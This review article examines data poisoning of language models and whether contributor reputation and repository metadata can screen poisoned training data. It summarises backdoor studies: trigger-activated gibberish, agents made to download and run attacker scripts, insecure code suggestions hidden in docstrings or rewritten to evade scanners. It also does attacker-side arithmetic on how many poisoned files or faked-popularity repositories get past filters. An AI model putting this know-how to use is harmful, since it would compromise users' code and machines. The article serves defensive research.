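# Contributor Reputation and Repository Metadata as Defences Against Poisoned Training Data

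## Training data, poisoning and reputation signals

Data poisoning is the planting of material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to it because their developers gather text and code from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) observed that people who build datasets harvest from anonymous, unverified sources, whereas conventional computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders out.

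Programmers face a related problem because they build most applications from components that strangers maintain, and an attacker who corrupts one component reaches everyone who uses it. Software supply-chain security, the field that deals with such attacks, has developed rough guides for deciding whom to trust, including who wrote the component, how old the author's account is, how many people use the project, and how carefully its owners run it. A reputation signal is any fact about a source, other than its content, that someone uses to judge whether to trust it.

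The same signals could in principle screen training data before a model learns from it. No published study seems to have tested this directly by poisoning a corpus, filtering it by reputation, training a model on what is left and checking whether the attack still works. The evidence therefore comes from related experiments and incidents, and applying it here requires some inference.

### How text and code reach a model

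Much of the world's public code is on GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share their projects. A German news report, heise online's *GitHub*, put the site at more than 180 million users and 630 million projects in October 2025. Some developers who train models on this code crawl the site themselves, and others start from a published snapshot. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes one such snapshot, released by a company that hosts models and datasets. It holds over 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million projects in 770 languages. The crawler copied each project as it stood in the summer of 2025, without its history of past changes.

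The process for cleaning raw copies is fairly standard. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual operations for code: identify the programming language, screen licences and metadata, remove machine-generated or sensitive files, and remove near-duplicates. The order varies. The pipeline in *Seed-Coder* (2025) first removes exact and near-duplicates, then applies a few simple rules to remove anything that isn't code, and then uses a language model to grade the quality of each remaining file.

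Popularity already influences deduplication. For The Stack v3, the builders split each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and estimated how many runs two files share, as a fraction of all the runs that occur in either. They grouped files that scored 0.7 or more into clusters and kept one file per cluster for the training version. According to Hugging Face, they chose that file by most stars, then most forks (GitHub's measures of popularity), then a permissive licence, then the earliest creation date.

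Hugging Face does not present this rule as a defence, but it should offer some protection. If an attacker copies a well-known file, alters a few lines and publishes the result in an obscure project, the rule will usually keep the original and discard the copy. But if the attacker can make the copy look more popular than the original, the copy would replace the clean version in the training set. Both outcomes are inferred from the rule, not measured.

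Web pages are processed in a similar way. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) takes its general text mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One component draws on 99 snapshots of that archive, with the text extracted, limited to English, deduplicated, and sorted by several classifiers into five quality tiers. For code, the project also crawled GitHub and kept only projects with at least ten stars, which is a cruder filter. At least one current pipeline therefore already filters by reputation, though for quality rather than security.

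The data that survives goes into pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller sets, such as sample questions with good answers, or human judgements of which of two answers is better. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that developers may deliberately collect these smaller sets from large numbers of people, which gives attackers another way to insert poisoned data. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on pretraining data whose effects persist even after fine-tuning on clean examples.

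### Poison, triggers and backdoors

Suppose a prankster wants coding assistants to write code that prints "quack". The prankster publishes a thousand short, tidy, useful Python files. In each, a comment contains the words "teal heron", and the function beneath it prints "quack" before it does its job. A developer scrapes the files and trains a model on them along with the rest of its training data. The model then completes ordinary code normally, but when a programmer's file mentions a teal heron, the model adds a line that prints "quack".

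The thousand files are the poison, and the phrase is the trigger, the input that sets off the planted behaviour. That behaviour is a backdoor because it appears only when the trigger is present. If the model shows the planted behaviour on 90 of 100 test prompts that contain the phrase, the attack success rate is 90 percent. The attacker also wants the model to do well on all other prompts, since a model that always wrote bad code would attract investigation.

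A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone must later include the trigger in the model's input. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. For example, an attacker might want a model to recommend a certain product, or to write a common function badly, whenever an ordinary user asks. The rest of this discussion leaves out model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure or supplies a corrupted model, because the reputation of data sources is irrelevant to it.

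*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found researchers using "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small part of the data. These are separate difficulties for a filter. The share of the training data that is poison, counted in documents or in tokens, is called the poison rate.

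Two numbers describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of poisoned items that it removes. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly removes. Say the prankster's thousand files sit among ten million clean ones, a poison rate of about 0.01 percent of documents, and a filter throws out 700 of the poisoned files and two million of the clean ones. Its recall is 70 percent and its false-positive rate is 20 percent. With a small initial poison rate $p$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the poison rate after filtering is approximately

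$$p' \approx p \cdot \frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

In the example, the poison rate after filtering is 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.8, or a little under 0.004 percent. A strict filter that discards 90 percent of both poisoned and clean data leaves the poison rate unchanged. High recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate.

The number of poisoned files that remain also matters, not just the rates. The filter left 300 in place, which may be enough, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested in one set of pretraining experiments. If an attack depends on the count, even random deletion helps a little, until the attacker publishes more files.

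### What a code-hosting site records

Most reputation signals for code come from ordinary activity on sites like GitHub. A person opens an account and creates a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Each saved change is a commit, and the site records who made it and when. Someone without permission to change a repository can make a personal copy, called a fork, edit it, and submit the edits as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project, can then accept or refuse the request. Any user can also give a repository a star, which GitHub's glossary defines as a bookmark or a display of appreciation, without requiring that the user has read the code.

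These records, and a few from outside the site, provide four kinds of signal. The last column of the table shows what a dataset builder would find in The Stack v3's metadata.

| Kind of signal | Examples | Available in The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Stars, forks, downloads, number of other projects that depend on this one | Stars and forks |
| Identity and account age | Date the account opened, verified identity, membership of a known organisation | Date the repository opened; whether an organisation owns it |
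| Contribution behaviour | Accepted pull requests, length and regularity of activity, past collaborators | Number of commits; open issues and pull requests |
| Project security practice | Compulsory review of changes, signed releases, automated security scans, speed of repairs | None |

The columns match well only in the first row. A builder can apply a star threshold with one line of code. To learn how old the author's account is, or whether the project requires a second person to review changes, the builder would have to query GitHub again, perhaps 224 million times. That may explain why real pipelines use stars but mostly not the other kinds of signal.

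### Judging the source instead of the content

The quality filters described above, malware scanners and human code reviewers all judge content, so they can catch poison only when its content looks wrong. The teal heron files are short and well commented, and they run, so they don't look wrong. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large open dataset, used classifiers to keep educational, well-documented code, which a careful poisoner can write. NIST lists data filtering among the possible mitigations but adds that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

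A source signal avoids this problem. A filter that rejects week-old accounts with no stars rejects the prankster without anyone knowing about herons or quacking, and it would work equally well against a trigger that no researcher has thought of. It also needs little compute, at least for signals already in the metadata, because it only has to compare two integers, whereas running a language model over billions of files takes a great deal.

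Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about software in *ARMS*, which proposes scoring contributors to open-source projects. Most security work examines artifacts, meaning the code and packages themselves, but they argue that the people and programs behind the artifacts are now more vulnerable. Their scheme has three parties: someone who must decide whether to trust, someone who wants to be trusted, and a system that supplies the evidence. Applied to training data, the dataset builder would be the one deciding whom to trust.

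Reputation signals do not transfer smoothly to selecting training data, because people developed them for different decisions. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a study of contributor reputation in the Rust programming language's ecosystem, reviews how developers use these signals. Developers look for them when choosing a component to depend on or a project to join, and when reviewing a pull request, where the contributor's standing and past dealings with the team affect the outcome. In each of these decisions, a person considers a single case with the code at hand, and can ask questions or postpone the decision.

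Kalu and colleagues designed their scores to direct a maintainer's attention, not to accept or reject anything automatically. If a contributor has little history, the system recommends a closer look instead of a refusal, and it treats a missing signal as unknown rather than bad. A dataset builder with hundreds of millions of repositories can't look closely at most of them, so they have to either include or exclude the unknown ones. A rule that requires a minimum number of stars excludes them.

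A maintainer who turns away a good contributor may lose years of work, and one who accepts a bad change may ship it to every user. A dataset builder, by contrast, can discard many good files without noticeably affecting the model, though how many depends on what the files are. Error rates that would be intolerable in code review might therefore be acceptable when filtering training data.

### Three questions for every case

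Whether a signal separates poisoned data from clean data depends on both its recall and its false positive rate. Evidence on this question has to involve data that someone planted on purpose, or at least give a reason to think the signal would work equally well on planted data. A study showing that projects with many stars contain better code, or fewer accidental security flaws, is evidence about careless authors. It may not apply to poisoners, who act deliberately and may write better code than the average student whose code is in the corpus.

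Filtering on reputation excludes many honest contributors, because most people with no reputation are honest. By the figures heise online reported, more than 36 million of GitHub's 180 million users had joined in the previous twelve months, so a rule that required a year-old account would have excluded about one user in five. Their share of the code is probably smaller, since newcomers have had less time to write any. A star threshold disproportionately excludes students' exercises and specialised work with few readers. Some of that code is no loss, but some may be the only public code in an obscure language.

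Reputation signals differ in how hard they are for an attacker to fake. The standard method is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by running many accounts, which is easier when new accounts are easy to create. Any account can give a star, so a person with a thousand accounts can give a project a thousand stars. An attacker can get an old account by waiting, or by buying one if somebody is willing to sell. An accepted pull request needs a maintainer's agreement, but the attacker can be the maintainer of the project that accepts it. Anyone who runs a repository, including an attacker, can adopt good security settings. A long record of useful work on other people's projects is the hardest of these signals to acquire, but the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 built one.

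Automation is reducing the work needed to build some of these signals, such as a long list of accepted changes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) gives GitHub's count of 1.3 billion accepted pull requests in the year to September 2026, or about 108 million a month, compared with the 43 million a month that heise online had reported a year earlier. In September, AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40 percent of new pull requests, up from 17 percent in March.

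The attacker's effort also depends on how many sources need a good reputation. A few hundred files fit easily into one repository, so unless the filter also limits how much any single source can contribute, the attacker may need only one convincing project.

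## How few documents a pretraining attack needs

Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because they are trained on more text. An attacker would need 260 million tokens to make up 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token training set, which is a lot for an outsider to publish and get included. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents regardless of how much clean text is in the training set.

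### A constant count

The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

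The researchers planted a simple backdoor that makes a model write normally until a trigger string appears and then produce nonsense. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

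Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The same 250 documents were enough for both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. They totalled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the larger one's. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the gibberish starts after the smallest models have trained on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest on about 100 to 125.

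Experiments that used less compute showed the same pattern for other behaviours. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. Putting many of these samples in the same training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

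The count also dominated in fine-tuning. When the team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

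By this formula, poisoning a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than poisoning a dataset of 1,000, whatever success rate the attacker wants. According to the paper, other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact number means little, but the dependence on dataset size is clearly weak.

The number of examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a small agent issue hidden tool calls, which are commands to outside software that the user doesn't see. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples in the training data had no consistent effect.

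Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves. The same poisoned examples worked reliably once the researchers mixed in clean examples with the same task and format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour, and clean examples remove that ambiguity. Dataset builders therefore can't count on diluting poisoned data with clean data as a defence.

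### What the 250 documents do not establish

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model. Souly's team chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They state that they did not demonstrate any attack that survives realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

In their own small test of this point, they fine-tuned models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, this training targeted the exact behaviour that the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to hope that general safety training happens to cover it.

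Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the constant count holds for much larger models, or for harder behaviours such as writing backdoored code. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training set, rather than producing enough of it, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If that is right, it favours source-based filtering, which acts at this step.

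### Backdoors in agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and included full post-training. They trained three models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with poison mixed in. The models used the architecture of Alibaba's open Qwen3 family and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then put every model through three clean stages of post-training (example dialogues, preference data, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check), which turned it into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the backdoor gives them lasting control of the user's machine.

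The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths may occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is in use.

The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitated a conversation in which the agent sees the trigger and issues the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a routine software fix, that mentioned the connection between trigger and command in passing. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, declarations had a success rate of 92.7 percent after all post-training, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations. The researchers suggest that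 later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

With declarations making up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the average success rates after post-training were:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

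These numbers overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command 50.9 percent of the time with the file path and 1.8 percent with the rare string. The 32-attempt measure is still reasonable, since a deployed agent encounters the same trigger many times. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs, with three runs of the middle model ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for the file-path trigger.

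Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on capability tests. Ordinary capability tests would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

The increase with model size is worrying because the largest model here is tiny by commercial standards, but the trend may not hold generally. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study of poisoning through web comments, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one brand over another. With 0.1 percent of tokens poisoned, the bias that remained after clean fine-tuning was 7.4 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. These models are even smaller and the planted behaviour is different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to extrapolate to the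 largest models.

### Rates, tokens and documents

One study finds a constant count and the other reports rates because their experiments were designed differently. Souly and colleagues held the poison fixed and varied the clean text, which let them separate the effect of the count from the effect of the share. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 percent always meant 100 million tokens and the rate was equivalent to the count. They set 0.1 percent as the attacker's budget rather than discovering it as a threshold, and the main experiments don't show whether the same 100 million tokens would work in a corpus ten times as large.

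The team also tried smaller budgets with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare-string trigger. The conversion to tokens is by multiplication. The document count in the top row is an estimate based on the lower two rows, where documents average 200 tokens.

| Poison rate | Tokens of poison | Documents | Success rate after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
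| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The smallest amount of poisoned text is close to the 420,000 tokens that were enough to produce gibberish at every model size. About the same amount of text can therefore create either a reliable backdoor of the simplest kind or a dangerous one that works on 1.4 percent of prompts when the agent has 32 attempts at each. The attack did better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which the authors attribute to noise, since each row is a single run. The success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak.

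Every run with 250 documents failed, at all model sizes and with both triggers. For the more dangerous file-path trigger in the largest model, the threshold therefore lies somewhere between 250 documents and about 500,000, which nearly always worked.

Dilution may also matter more for this attack than for gibberish. In a training set of 40 billion tokens, 50,000 documents gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.8 percent with the rare string. The same number of documents in 100 billion tokens gave the larger model 0.8 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance.

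When judging a filter, it is best to assume, pessimistically, that an attack needs only 250 documents. That number is right for simple sabotage, but an attack that takes over an agent probably needs more.

### Why filtering is hard

Hu's team discuss data curation as a defence, including preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. They say this is difficult because the amount of poison is so small that "filters need to have near-perfect recall", and because declarations are ordinary prose. Filters that look for known signatures or anomalies have little to detect, since declarations have no conversation format and, in the case of the file-path trigger, no strange string.

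Tests of existing filters support the point about disguise. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed subtly wrong text and code to AI crawlers. They checked a sample of the code by hand and found defects, such as broken logic, in 66.5 percent of it. They then ran the code through the published cleaning steps of StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6 percent of it passed, compared with 95.0 percent of unfiltered files from GitHub. Filtering at those rates would leave the poison rate at 98.5 percent of its original value. One pipeline for web text removed 99.9 percent of the service's prose, but it also removed 99.8 percent of genuine technical documentation.

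The same researchers tested poison from three published backdoor attacks. It passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

Filters built to catch poison can also fail. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of a filter that discards improbable-looking text, with false positives limited to 5 percent. On one set of poisoned exam questions, the filter caught 2.8 percent of the poison, less than deleting 5 percent of the data at random would have caught. It failed because the poisoned questions were more fluent than the clean ones.

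Judging the source gets round the disguise, but the need for near-perfect recall applies to every filter.

### How many documents the attacker must plant

Suppose an attack needs $n$ documents in the final training set, and a filter with recall $r$ stands in the way. If the filter treats each document separately, the attacker has to plant

$$N = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

documents to land $n$ of them on average. Graf and colleagues use the same division to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to try.

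| Recall | Left over from 250 planted | Planted to land 250 | Planted to land 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 625 | 6,250 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 99.9% | usually none | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

Even a mediocre filter defeats an attacker who doesn't expect one. If someone plants 250 documents and the filter removes 60 percent, 100 are left, and 100 documents failed in every one of Souly's pretraining runs. An attacker who does expect the filter can plant more. Each time the share of poison that gets through falls tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many documents. Finding places to put them is harder than writing them, which a language model can do. For the 0.1 percent experiments, Hu's team had one write varied documents on 10,000 topics.

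The formula also overstates the protection a source-based filter gives, because the files in one repository pass or fail together. If a filter rejects 99 percent of an attacker's repositories and each one holds 250 poisoned files, the attacker needs only one acceptance. If the filter's mistakes are independent, 100 repositories give a 63 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and 300 give a 95 percent chance. Setting up that many repositories is far easier than placing single files in 25,000 separate ones.

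The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A rule such as "at least ten stars" has no random element, and an attacker can read it in the dataset's documentation or guess it. The rule catches every poisoned repository with nine stars and none with ten. A recall of 99 percent on past poison would show that 99 percent of it came from repositories with fewer than ten stars, but not how well the rule works once attackers know about it.

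For a source-based filter, a price is therefore more informative than a recall. If it costs an attacker $c$ to get one source accepted, and one source can carry $k$ documents, then landing $n$ documents costs about

$$\frac{c\,n}{k}.$$

A builder can raise this cost by choosing signals that are expensive to fake, which increases $c$, or by limiting how much each source may contribute, which reduces $k$. The builder cannot control $n$, and the experiments suggest that it grows slowly or not at all as training sets get bigger.

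### Five million clean files for 248 bad ones

Because poisoned files are so rare, a filter can also discard far more clean files than poisoned ones. In a corpus of 100 million files, of which 250 are poisoned, a filter with 99 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate would remove about 248 poisoned files and about 5 million clean ones. About one in every 20,000 discarded files would be poisoned.

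These error rates are close to the best that researchers have reported. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-text datasets. Across 19 kinds of attack, it removed on average 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data. The filter compares the content of examples across the whole dataset rather than judging their source. It failed against some attacks that its authors designed to evade it, and it also removed data from unpoisoned datasets.

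At these ratios, a rejection is almost no evidence that a particular file is malicious. A reviewer who spent one minute on each rejected file would need about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years of full-time work, to find the 248 poisoned ones. The false-positive rate would have to be about 2.5 per million for half of the rejected files to be poisoned. A reputation signal is unlikely to get close to that rate, because so many honest newcomers have no reputation.

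This rules out using reputation to detect poisoners, but not using it to decide which files to admit. A builder who excludes files automatically doesn't need to investigate them or accuse anyone, and losing 5 percent of a large corpus probably does little harm unless the losses fall mostly on one kind of code.

A builder also can't tell from the discarded files whether the filter is working. A filter that caught none of the poison would discard the same 5 million clean files, so its total would be only 248 lower. To measure recall, the builder would have to plant harmless test poison in advance and count how much gets through. For a source-based filter, the test files would need the kind of accounts and project histories that a determined attacker would give them.

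## Poisoned repositories and code-writing models

If a coding assistant suggests an insecure setting and the programmer accepts it, the flaw ends up in a finished program, where an attacker can exploit it. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause such suggestions just by adding files to the public code used to train an assistant.

### Teaching a model an insecure default

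The team trained two code completion models, one using the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and the other that of Pythia, an older system behind a completion tool in Microsoft's Visual Studio. They trained the models on 2,800 repositories picked at random from the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories.

The attack targeted three decisions that programmers often get wrong. The attacker wanted the model to suggest ECB, an encryption mode that reveals when two blocks of a message are identical. The attacker also wanted it to suggest the obsolete security protocol SSLv3 and too few rounds for turning a password into a key.

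The researchers made the poison by inserting a line with the insecure choice into each of 800 ordinary files. For the encryption and protocol attacks, they added 800 more files with harmless uses of the same software module, which kept the model's other suggestions accurate. The trigger was the point in a program where the choice comes up, so the attacker didn't need to add anything to the victim's code.

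The researchers also aimed the attack at particular projects. Code from one source often contains identifying text, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the name of an internal module. Some poisoned files included this text and used the insecure option, while others left it out and used the secure option. The table shows how often the model's top suggestion was the insecure option.

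| Model and insecure option | Clean model | Attack on everyone | Targeted attack: target's files | Targeted attack: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

The untargeted attack worked very well on GPT-2, and the poisoned models completed other code as accurately as clean ones. The targeted attack was less precise because the models also made the insecure suggestion in many files outside the target. It became much more precise when the attacker could fine-tune the model directly. ECB, an insecure encryption mode, was then GPT-2's top suggestion in 73.6 percent of the target's files and 0.3 percent of others.

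Schuster and colleagues also considered a defence based on repository size. The 800 poisoned files came to about 180,000 lines on average, and only 1.5 percent of repositories were that large. However, excluding those repositories would have discarded 42 percent of the lines in the corpus. The attacker could also split the files among several repositories. Capping how much each repository contributes would discard less code than excluding the large ones, but the team did not test a cap.

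### Hiding the insecure code from scanners

These poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain view, so static analysers, which search code for known flaws without running it, could find them. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) confirmed this with an off-the-shelf rule that caught every poisoned file in one of their tests. They then devised two ways to evade such detection.

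The Covert attack puts the poisoned code inside a docstring, the text that describes what a function does. Analysers usually skip docstrings, but models learn from them. The TrojanPuzzle attack also leaves out the most suspicious word of the insecure code. Each poisoned example replaces it with a random word that also appears elsewhere in the file, so the model learns to copy the word from there. When a real program contains the missing word in that other place, the model copies it and completes the insecure code.

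The team fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2 percent) were poisoned. They counted a prompt as a success if any of its ten suggestions contained the planted flaw. Plain poison succeeded on 41.9 percent of prompts, Covert on 41.3 percent and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4 percent. Doubling the clean data lowered these rates only slightly, to 36.3, 34.8 and 20.0 percent.

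In both attacks the model still writes recognisably insecure code, so a programmer who scans its suggestions can catch it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed to avoid this detection. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code, keeping the flaw, until static analysers no longer flag it. A further round of rewriting gets the code past language models that look for vulnerabilities. The poisoned model then reproduces the disguised code, which passes the same checks.

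None of these disguises would affect a check on who published the files.

### Twenty poisoned functions

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that summarise code in words. Some companies use such summaries when they review pull requests, so a model that describes malicious code as harmless could help an attacker get it accepted. In each poisoned example, the researchers inserted a line of code and replaced the function's description with a fixed, reassuring sentence.

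The researchers describe two main ways for an attacker to get poisoned code into a dataset. The attacker can submit pull requests to popular repositories and wait for a dataset builder to collect the result, or publish a new repository and use many accounts to star, fork and watch it. Both depend on builders selecting repositories by popularity, which the attacker either gets from an established project or fakes. The researchers also mention republishing a poisoned copy of a whole dataset, but think this less practical because developers mostly use datasets from a few elite institutions. This reliance on elite institutions is itself a defence by reputation, applied to datasets instead of repositories.

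The paper does not discuss how a maintainer's review could stop poison submitted through a pull request. In its example, a function that reverses a string gets a description saying that it loads training data from disk, which gives a maintainer who reads the change an obvious reason to refuse it. An attacker who owns the repository avoids this review but has to make the repository popular. Poison that looks correct, such as a plausible but insecure default, would suit pull requests better.

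The researchers expected either route to yield very little poison, so they tested small amounts. They found that half the repositories in CodeSearchNet's Java collection, a standard dataset of functions with descriptions, contribute at least 20 functions, so one accepted repository could supply 20 poisoned examples. They fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, with 20 poisoned examples in datasets of different sizes. The attack failed on PLBART at every dataset size tested. The table gives the success rates for the other two models.

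| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 examples | CodeT5+, 300,000 examples | CodeT5, 454,451 examples | CodeT5+, 454,451 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line of code every time | 82.9% | 61.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Line varied by simple rules | 51.8% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Line written by a language model | under 2% | about 49% | 0% | 0.02% |

With 300,000 examples and a poison rate of 0.0067 percent, the best attack still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. In the full dataset, where the poison rate was 0.004 percent, the highest success rate fell to 14.1 percent. Wang and colleagues describe this as successfully implanting a backdoor, which is accurate but overstates the result, since most combinations hardly worked.

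The sharp drop seems to conflict with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. Twenty examples may be close to the minimum, where small changes in the data make a large difference. The results are also erratic. The rule-based trigger succeeded about 10 percent of the time on CodeT5 with 250,000 examples and 51.8 percent of the time with 300,000.

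The training settings also helped the attacker. The models were updated after every example, so each poisoned example got its own update. In a separate test with 0.1 percent poison, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80 percent with this setting to under 5 percent when each update combined 32 examples. Large training runs combine far more examples per update, so the figure of 20 does not directly apply to them.

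### Formatting as a trigger

All these summariser triggers are pieces of text that a filter could in principle find. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the code's formatting as the trigger instead. Many programmers run a tool that automatically standardises their spacing and line breaks, and 68 percent of the leading Python repositories the researchers examined enforce a style on pull requests. Their backdoored model writes insecure code when the programmer's existing code follows the Yapf style.

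In this attack, someone fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face. This is model poisoning, so filtering repositories would not stop it. The attack is still relevant here because it shows how hard a trigger can be to see in the data.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on over 100,000 real scripts in five styles, to teach it to tell the styles apart. They then used about 13,600 to 32,700 further examples for each type of flaw, half of them poisoned. When tested on real scripts suited to each flaw, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder produced vulnerable code in 35.3 to 95.2 percent of cases with the trigger style, depending on the flaw, compared with 1.1 to 9.5 percent without it. The attack was weaker on randomly chosen real scripts, and for one flaw, in database queries, it succeeded only 1 percent of the time.

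The poisoned models also became worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard test, the original model solved 85.4 percent of problems and the poisoned versions solved 73.8 to 82.9 percent. A careful user might notice the larger drops, though Tran and colleagues call the loss minimal. Instructing the model to write secure code made almost no difference to the attack.

When the researchers combined the poisoned examples and the real scripts into a single training set, the backdoor did not take hold. This failure is more relevant to data poisoning than the attack itself. Based on the sizes they report, poison would have made up roughly 6 to 12 percent of that set, far more than an outsider could expect to plant in a public corpus. The researchers attribute the failure to the imbalance between poisoned and clean examples. Another likely reason is that about a fifth of the real scripts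 paired the trigger style with normal code, which trained the model against the backdoor. Any large public corpus would contain such counterexamples, so a common formatting style may be a poor trigger for an attacker who can only publish files.

### Finding triggers that look unnatural

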